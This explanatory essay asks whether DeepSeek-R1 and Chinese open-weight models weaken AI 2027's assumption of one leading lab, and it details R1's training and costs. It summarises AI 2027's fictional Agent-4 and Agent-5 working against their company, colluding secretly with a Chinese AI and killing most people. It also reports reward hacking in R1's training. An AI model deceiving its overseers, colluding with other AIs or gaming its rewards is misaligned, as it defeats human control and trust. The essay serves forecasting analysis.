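# DeepSeek-R1, Chinese open models and the assumption of a single leading AI laboratory

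## What does AI 2027 assume about who leads, and why does it matter?

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. It runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s, and in it one American company builds AI systems that take over AI research, improve very fast, and end up deciding what happens to everyone else. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a language model competitive with o1, which the American company OpenAI had released only a month earlier. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run it on their own machines and modify it. More Chinese open-weight models followed. These releases made leads in AI look short, and made a story in which one company stays in front look less plausible. Whether they actually weaken the forecast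 depends on what kind of lead the story needs.

### The authors and the plot

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar scenario in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander turned the team's material into a narrative. To avoid singling out real companies, they invented OpenBrain, which leads in America, and DeepCent, which leads in China.

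In AI 2027, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres by late 2025 and concentrating on AI that speeds up AI research. Its model Agent-1 helps its researchers through 2026. Agent-2, in January 2027, is nearly as good as the best human research engineers, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. China has begun to merge its AI companies into one effort around DeepCent, and in February its spies steal Agent-2. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against the company.

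A whistleblower makes this public in October. The story then splits on whether a committee of executives and officials decides to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 a system the two designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, takes over most of its American competitors' computing power, and trains more transparent models that stay under human control. The United States reaches a deal with China that favors the American side, and a very small group of people ends up controlling the AIs in a rich and mostly peaceful world.

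The authors offer this as one plausible path and recommend neither ending. They call much of it guesswork, consider the part up to the end of 2026 better grounded, and think the events of 2027 could unfold about five times faster or slower. In a November 2025 note on the web version of *AI 2027*, they add that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever human minds can), but that their median dates were somewhat later.

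### The gaps the authors state

The authors put a figure, or something near one, on OpenBrain's lead at several points.

| Time in the story | Who trails OpenBrain | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other AI companies | 3–9 months |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About six months |
| February 2027 | DeepCent | Steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model |
| July 2027 | Other American companies | Release models approaching the one OpenBrain had in January |
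| August to October 2027 | DeepCent | Two months |
| November 2027, race ending | DeepCent | Three months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Roughly level |

The 3–9 months come with the words "we imagine" and without an argument in the story itself. For DeepCent's six months there is a reason, which is compute: the processing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI models. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and in mid-2026 the whole country has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, much of it on older hardware. (The authors attach a footnote on R1 to this gap, in which they judge that DeepSeek was really further behind OpenAI than the release dates suggest.)

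DeepCent is closer to OpenBrain in August 2027 than it was a year earlier because of the theft of OpenBrain's model. Just before the theft, AI 2027 describes China as falling behind on algorithms because its models are weaker. Afterwards, DeepCent has the model OpenBrain had in February but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of compute. The two-month gap therefore depends on the theft, and is little evidence of how close DeepCent could have come without it.

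Open-weight models appear only once, briefly, in AI 2027. In early 2026 several public models, including an open-weight one, match or beat Agent-0, which was OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. A footnote implies about eight months between those two OpenBrain releases, so the open model can't be more than about eight months behind Agent-0. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025), speaking for himself and not for the team, puts the leading companies' AIs in the scenario a year or two ahead of the best open-source ones. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Alexander is counting from models that the companies haven't released yet.

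The public lag is the time between the release of one model and the release of a rival's model of equal measured ability. The internal lead is how far one laboratory's best unreleased system is ahead of its rivals' best systems. Anyone with access to both released models can estimate the public lag, but outsiders mostly have to guess at the internal lead.

By July 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's public products are far behind its internal models. It has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3, so its best public product is still some version of Agent-1, while its American competitors are releasing models that approach Agent-2. A customer comparing products at that point would probably rank the competitors first, even though OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 internally. That impression ends when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Alexander expects real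 companies to behave in much the same way, because he thinks that during explosive progress they would rather spend their resources on going faster than on releasing new models.

### Four claims in one assumption

AI 2027 assumes that one laboratory is clearly ahead of all others when AI begins to automate AI research, and that it stays ahead. This single-leading-lab assumption combines four separate claims.

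1. One American company is clearly ahead of its American rivals.
2. America is ahead of China.
3. The lead lasts, or grows, once AI does the research.
4. The leader can use its lead to stop rivals and defenders from catching up.

A reader can accept some of these assumptions and reject others. Someone might think that America is ahead of China but still expect three or four American companies to stay level with one another. Someone else might accept that OpenBrain would have a long lead but doubt that the company could do much with it.

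None of the four has much to do with how soon superintelligence arrives. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, lists what the scenario's short timeline requires. AI must speed up its own development enormously, lose its uneven strengths and weaknesses, and improve inside the laboratory without much feedback from the world, and people must start the process without much help from AI. The list doesn't include who leads, and that seems right, apart from any delay caused by splitting the chips among several companies. Who leads does matter to how the scenario ends.

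In AI 2027, a ten-member committee can decide humanity's future in October 2027 only because no other company has a system comparable to OpenBrain's Agent-4. If a second American company had one, a vote to stop using Agent-4 would give that company the lead, and the committee's caution would achieve little. AI 2027 recognizes this problem. Even with its lead, OpenBrain can sustain its slowdown only after the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The competitors' chiefs accept in return for places in the merged project, which they probably would not have done if they had thought they were winning.

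The secrecy in AI 2027 also depends on OpenBrain's lead. When OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, only some 200 employees, 50 officials and the spies have full knowledge of it. A competitor with an equal model would have a commercial reason to sell it, and the public, Congress and America's allies would learn what such systems can do months earlier than they do in the story. In July 2025, in comments under his post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) wrote that he would feel more optimistic if several American companies were all within three months of the frontier (the most capable models in existence, released or not), even during the takeoff. He added that at least one of them would also need an AI with good values, which he thought unlikely.

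The plot of AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain's lead over China being small enough to argue against a pause and large enough to argue against a treaty. In October, executives who want to keep Agent-4 running argue that DeepCent is just two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. By November, in the race ending, the gap is three months and China offers large concessions for a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop when they are winning.

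AI 2027 depends on a narrow American lead. If China were two years behind, the committee could have halted Agent-4 for a year and still been first. A strong Chinese laboratory a few months behind the best American one is therefore consistent with the scenario, which includes such a laboratory throughout. A Chinese laboratory that matched the Americans' unreleased systems without stealing anything, or one that had fallen years behind, would count against the scenario.

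The third claim, that the lead lasts, depends on AI speeding up AI research. AI 2027 divides AI progress into growth in compute and algorithmic progress, which is any improvement that yields more ability from the same compute. Its AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. If a company using AI achieves in one week what would otherwise have taken a week and a half, its multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It excludes growth in compute, which accounts for about half of progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold.

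A leader with better AI gets a higher multiplier, which in turn gives it better AI. More compute also helps, because both human and AI researchers need to run experiments. In August 2027 OpenBrain has both advantages (its multiplier is 25 against DeepCent's 10), and AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen. It also rules out the usual ways of catching up. OpenBrain has stopped releasing its best models, so there is less to learn from. Its security has improved, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on. Talent no longer helps much either, because by December 2027 AI systems do all the research in both countries. AI 2027 grants that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of compute, and gives DeepSeek's V3 model as an example.

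The third claim has a weakness, because it requires further breakthroughs as well as a fast researcher. AI 2027 explains that a multiplier changes the speed of research but not its limits. If ordinary research would reach those limits after five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days. If the leader then stalled, a rival two months behind would catch up. In the story, Agent-4 will soon reach the limits of its own design, and OpenBrain keeps its lead because Agent-5, a substantially new design, arrives in time. The slowdown ending shows how quickly a lead can disappear without such breakthroughs. OpenBrain spends October training a weaker and safer model, and by December DeepCent is level. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because it now has five times DeepCent's compute.

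The deaths in 2030 depend most directly on the leader's ability to stop others. By mid-2028 in the race ending, Agent-5 has nearly complete control of OpenBrain's compute and is advising most of the people who might have restrained it. The only other mind that understands what is happening is DeepCent's AI, which is also hostile to humans and prefers a deal. No independent AI of comparable strength is left to build vaccines, secure networks or warn people. In the slowdown ending, people use the same kind of advantage on purpose. American cyberattacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%, later by 40%. In 2030, a coup planned by the AIs of both countries brings down the Chinese government.

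Alexander compares having superintelligence to being the only country with nuclear weapons, because whoever has it first has a strong incentive to use it before the other side catches up. The analogy assumes that a lead of a few months matters a great deal. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario greatly increases the leading AI's powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly unchanged. Kokotajlo replies in his comments that, at the speeds he expects, a six-month lead is probably too much for defenders to overcome. Neither has a precedent to support his view, and of the four claims, this one has the least evidence for or against it.

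### What a Chinese release can test

A Chinese model release is direct evidence about America's public lead over China, which is the gap between the release dates of comparable models. When DeepSeek releases a model as good as one that OpenAI released some weeks earlier, it proves that a Chinese laboratory could build such a model by that date. America's internal lead may be much longer, since OpenAI may have had the model, or a better one, for months before releasing it. DeepSeek may have been holding something back too, though a company trying to make its name has less reason to.

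DeepSeek-R1 is only indirect evidence about how far a leading American laboratory would be ahead of its American rivals. If a company short of chips can get close to OpenAI, then Google or Anthropic, with far more chips, presumably can too. They can also study and reuse whatever the Chinese laboratory worked out once the weights are public. Comparing the American companies' own models would be a more direct test.

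Whether a lead would last is harder to assess. AI 2027's claim concerns a period when AI does most of the research and the leader has stopped publishing. Human researchers built R1 while American companies were selling access to their best models, so it is evidence about that later period only by analogy. Whether a leader could shut everyone else out is a separate question. Critics who say the scenario ignores open models have a reasonable argument here, because no company or government can take back an open-weight model once defenders have downloaded it. But the model would still have to be strong enough to help them against an AI some months ahead of it, and its release date doesn't show whether it would be.

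## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and how was R1 made?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of two large models, R1-Zero and R1, and six smaller ones. All eight are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had shown that this worked four months earlier with o1-preview, but had said little about the training. DeepSeek explained its method in enough detail for others to try it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) claims performance comparable to o1's on reasoning tasks. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

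*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* in September 2025. Most of what outsiders know about R1's training comes from DeepSeek's own papers, although other groups have since made the central method work on smaller models.

### The base model

R1 and R1-Zero both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to behave like an assistant. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). It is a "mixture of experts", meaning its layers contain many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. It therefore takes far less computation to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size.

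According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3-Base was the strongest open base model then available, especially in code and mathematics.

That strength mattered, because the training that produced R1 builds on things a model can already do some of the time. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek explains that V3-Base had read a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. It could therefore already produce plausible attempts at hard problems, and later training could pick out the good ones. (Some of the web pages it had read also contained answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose.)

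### R1-Zero: learning from right and wrong answers

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant by first training it to imitate good answers, many of them written by people. DeepSeek skipped this step, called supervised fine-tuning, when it trained R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would hold the model back, partly because people rarely write down the checking and second thoughts that go into solving a hard problem. They started with reinforcement learning instead, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

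The rewards came from simple rules. For a mathematics question, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

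DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science (all multiple choice) and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. Writing is even harder to score. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that people's preferences about text are subjective, while a program can verify answers to mathematics and code problems.

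Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek's researchers had published in early 2024, uses these rewards to update the model. It has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A rule gives each answer a reward.
3. Each answer gets an advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).
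4. Training changes the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, which is about +1.73. Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, which is about −0.58. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

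| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on training. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, it learns nothing from that question, because no answer is better than the group's average. DeepSeek therefore needed hard questions and a base model good enough to occasionally solve some of them. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces any muddled step in a correct answer.

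Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. The first limits how much any one update can gain by making an answer more or less likely than it was when the model wrote it. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, an earlier copy that DeepSeek periodically replaced with a newer one.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This takes a lot of memory and computing, and the prediction is difficult because the first model may correct a mistake later in the answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. This suggests that GRPO mainly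 saved computing and effort, and that a rival without GRPO could probably have got similar results with PPO.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high school competition in which every answer is a number. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew steadily longer, although the rewards didn't depend on length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps.

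Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero as developing its strategies on its own, and they call one passage, in which the model interrupts itself to rework an equation, an "aha moment". R1-Zero did this on its own in the sense that they gave it no examples to imitate at this stage, but V3-Base had already been trained on plenty of text in which people check their work, and GRPO can only strengthen things that the model sometimes writes anyway. They conclude something similar, that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute bring it out.

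### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, its text was hard to follow, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

1. **First fine-tuning.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate them.
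2. **First reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek trained the result on reasoning questions, much as it had trained R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 more on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them reused from V3's training, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
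4. **Second reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek mixed reasoning questions with general ones. Rules scored the reasoning questions, and separate AI models scored the general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The scores after each stage show what the extra work achieved.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
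| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Most of R1's gain over R1-Zero was in following instructions and giving answers that people like. R1 is barely better at competition mathematics and is worse at graduate-level science. The first fine-tuning made the model much worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples, and the later stages recovered the loss. R1 also improved at programming, with its Codeforces rating rising by 283 points in the last stage, although Guo and colleagues call that stage's improvements in code and mathematics marginal.

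The simplest part of the training therefore produced most of the mathematical ability. A rival that wanted a system for internal research, and didn't care whether its reasoning was pleasant to read, could have stopped at R1-Zero or soon after. DeepSeek gave R1's reasoning a friendly first-person style because it thought users would find it more engaging, but it warns that the style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

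DeepSeek had less success where no rule could check the answer. When it used an AI model to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its trainers want. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, and Guo and colleagues consider training for longer an unsolved problem. This limits how far R1's method alone could automate AI research, because a program can't check whether an experiment was worth running as easily as it can check whether new code runs faster.

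### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition-style mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
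| Aider-Polyglot | Writing and editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and contest programming. o1 was ahead in science and on one of the two software engineering tests, and far ahead at recalling facts. Models learn facts mostly in pre-training, so the gap in recall probably reflects the base models more than the reasoning training.

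DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China. Small gaps between the two models' scores could come from how each company ran the tests. A model can also do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. DeepSeek removed from its pre-training data about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but it admits that its filter would miss a reworded question.

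The claim that R1 was close to o1 at reasoning holds up on newer questions, which are a better check. On AIME 2025, which appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one problem on a 15-problem exam. On 24 January 2025, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

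The software engineering scores need more careful reading, because AI 2027 is about AI that does research and most AI research involves writing software. R1 and o1 were level on SWE-bench Verified, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, scored slightly higher than both, at 50.8%. R1 was only modestly better than V3, which scored 42.0%. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because each one takes a long time to evaluate, which slows training. R1 matched o1 at solving self-contained problems, but it couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

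Even so, others found R1 useful for research. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that Huan Sun and colleagues tested it on scientific tasks such as analyzing and visualizing data. R1 was among the best models at balancing ability against cost, though it wasn't the most accurate.

### Smaller models and replications

The six smaller models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It fine-tuned existing open models, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama from the American company Meta, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. Once those examples existed, two or three training passes over them were enough to give the smaller models much of R1's skill. Guo and colleagues report that the distilled models reason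 better than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models.

Other groups soon repeated the reinforcement learning as well. In April 2025, *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) listed several of these projects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had started Open-R1 to reproduce the full sequence of stages in public. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was training small models in the style of R1-Zero, and TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, aimed to do the same at low cost. DeepScaleR fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, less than a four-hundredth of R1's size, on just 40,000 mathematics problems and reported state-of-the-art results.

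*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a replication published in March, simplified the recipe. It used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It dropped DeepSeek's format reward, and the base model still learned the right format quickly. In preliminary experiments, more complicated rewards were unnecessary and gave the model more room for reward hacking.

These projects confirm that the method works and that a small group can use it, but they didn't rebuild R1. The early replications were smaller in scale and limited to mathematics and coding, according to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025). The best 7-billion-parameter model on the April list scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek had published only samples of its training data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, concludes that the best choice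 of algorithm and reward was still an open question.

The replications are also evidence about where R1's ability came from. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Gibney that the evidence was by then fairly clear that pure reinforcement learning can give very high performance. If so, a leading laboratory could not expect to keep the method to itself for long. A rival still needed a strong base model to apply it to, and in January 2025 far fewer groups could train one than could run GRPO.

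### Forty-six days or 130?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full version of o1 on 5 December. R1 followed 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version. People tend to quote whichever figure supports their view of how large the gap was.

The 46 days are the public lag, provided that R1 and o1 count as equals. That is fair for mathematics and contest programming, but not for factual knowledge, where R1 had not caught up at all. (Counting from the 17 December version that DeepSeek actually used for comparison would make the gap 34 days.)

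The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 measure how long DeepSeek took to release a strong reasoning model after OpenAI had shown that such models worked. This is the better figure for judging how quickly a competitor can follow a breakthrough when the leader keeps its method secret. DeepSeek's work began earlier, however, since its researchers had published GRPO months before o1-preview appeared. The two models also weren't equals, because o1-preview was weaker than the full o1. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that even V3, its ordinary chat model, beat o1-preview on MATH-500.

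Neither figure includes holding time, the period when a laboratory uses a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI must have had o1-preview for some time before releasing it in September. If DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was ready, OpenAI's real head start was longer than 130 days by at least the time it held o1-preview.

DeepSeek probably had a holding time too. The V3 report, from December 2024, describes how DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Some version of R1 therefore existed before V3 came out, weeks before R1's public release, though it may have been weaker than the released version. The main reinforcement learning runs took only about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, so most of the 130 days must have gone on experiments, preparing data, and deciding when to publish.

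## Did R1 show that computing power matters less than was thought?

R1 mostly did not show that computing power matters less than was thought. It showed that by late 2024 a company with good methods could train a strong reasoning model with about $6 million worth of chip time. But chip prices had been falling and methods improving quickly for years, and DeepSeek owned many more chips than it used for R1. The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were comparing the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do.

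### What the cost figures measure

The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underneath R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for V3's training and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this excludes its earlier research and trial runs. The rent is also hypothetical, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

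The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to V3's published design and gets about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore fits the usual relationship between a model's size and the compute it needs. Outsiders still can't confirm every input to the figure, such as how much text DeepSeek trained V3 on.

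DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 itself in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of its paper. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes the cost of developing V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, and of preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

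The third figure, about $1.6 billion, is an outside estimate of DeepSeek's total spending on servers, made by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. It first appeared on 31 January 2025 in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which puts the cost of operating the servers at another $944 million. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald gave $1.3 billion for the servers when it covered the same analysis, so SemiAnalysis may have revised the number. DeepSeek shares the servers with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training.

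| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's final training, at an assumed rent | Research, trial runs, salaries |
| $294,000 | Chip time for turning V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1, at the same rent | V3 itself, experiments on smaller models, salaries |
| About $1.6 billion | Estimated purchase cost of all the servers DeepSeek and High-Flyer share | Operating costs, salaries |

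None of these figures is the cost of R1. The first two add up to about $5.9 million, which is roughly what someone would pay to rent the chips for V3 and R1 if they already knew exactly what to do. Finding that out cost DeepSeek more, and nobody outside the company knows how much. The $1.6 billion is too high because DeepSeek still had the servers after it finished R1 and could train other models on them.

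People have nevertheless used the $1.6 billion as R1's price. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, says that early reports gave DeepSeek a $6 million budget and that the real cost was "probably closer to $1.6 billion". This replaces one misleading number with another. Patel and colleagues made the narrower complaint that quoting $6 million is like giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product.

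V3 and R1 together took about 2.9 million chip-hours. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had access to about 20,000 H800s and H100s, along with many weaker chips. Those 20,000 chips could have supplied the hours in about six days if used for nothing else. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for V3 and 512 for R1, which left most of its chips free for other work.

The reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the 2.9 million hours, which surprised some people. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its paper to avoid revealing how many chips it had. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed. DeepSeek's later figure supports him, unless most of the compute went on experiments that DeepSeek didn't count.

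### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given ability every year, so a model trained with little compute is surprising only if it used less than expected from the trend at that date.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same week as the SemiAnalysis estimate, Amodei tries to work this out for V3 by comparing it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He says Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay and cost "a few $10M's" to train. His argument has three steps.

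1. The cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper.
2. V3 was not quite as good. Amodei puts the shortfall at about a factor of two in training cost, which he considers generous to V3.
3. A model that much weaker should therefore have cost about eight times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

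V3 was on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $45 million, which is eight times V3's $5.6 million, and behind the trend if Sonnet cost less. Amodei won't give Sonnet's exact cost, but he concludes that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei has an obvious interest here, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. The result also depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which he calls a guess. In 2020 his own team estimated that better algorithms alone gave about a 1.68-fold improvement a year. At that rate, V3 would have been on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost about $19 million, and ahead of trend if Sonnet had cost "a few" tens of millions. Amodei thinks progress has sped up a lot since 2020, and the older estimate excludes improvements in hardware. Patel and colleagues also use the fourfold rate, which seems more reasonable, but nobody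 has measured the rate well enough to rule out V3 being somewhat ahead of trend.

A more popular comparison was with OpenAI. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the training cost of its foundation models at well over $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. OpenAI's best model at that time was GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3. If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall by a factor of about 11 over 21 months, which turns $100 million into about $9 million. So the trend explains most of the difference between Altman's figure and DeepSeek's, though not all of it, particularly as V3 was the better model. Altman may also have been counting work that DeepSeek left out.

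DeepSeek made real engineering advances, whether or not they put it ahead of the trend. Besides its mixture-of-experts design, V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory. A language model stores some information about every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing it, so longer conversations take more memory. DeepSeek's technique shrinks the stored information by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues, so each chip can serve more users. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, which improved the model for the same compute.

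Patel and colleagues, who otherwise play down the story, credit DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and ability first. Amodei acknowledges that this was the first time a Chinese company had demonstrated the expected fall in cost before others did. Both expected American companies to achieve the same savings soon. Patel and colleagues thought those companies would copy DeepSeek's published methods, while Amodei thought they were making similar progress anyway.

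R1 was much cheaper to use than o1, but it probably wasn't the cheapest way to get that level of reasoning even in the month it came out. Google had released another reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, about a month earlier. Patel and colleagues report that it was considerably cheaper to use than R1 and could handle much longer texts. It also beat R1 on the benchmarks Google reported, though there were only three. They think DeepSeek was selling access to R1 at cost to win customers, and doubt that Google was doing the same. If they're right, R1's low price made it look more efficient than it was.

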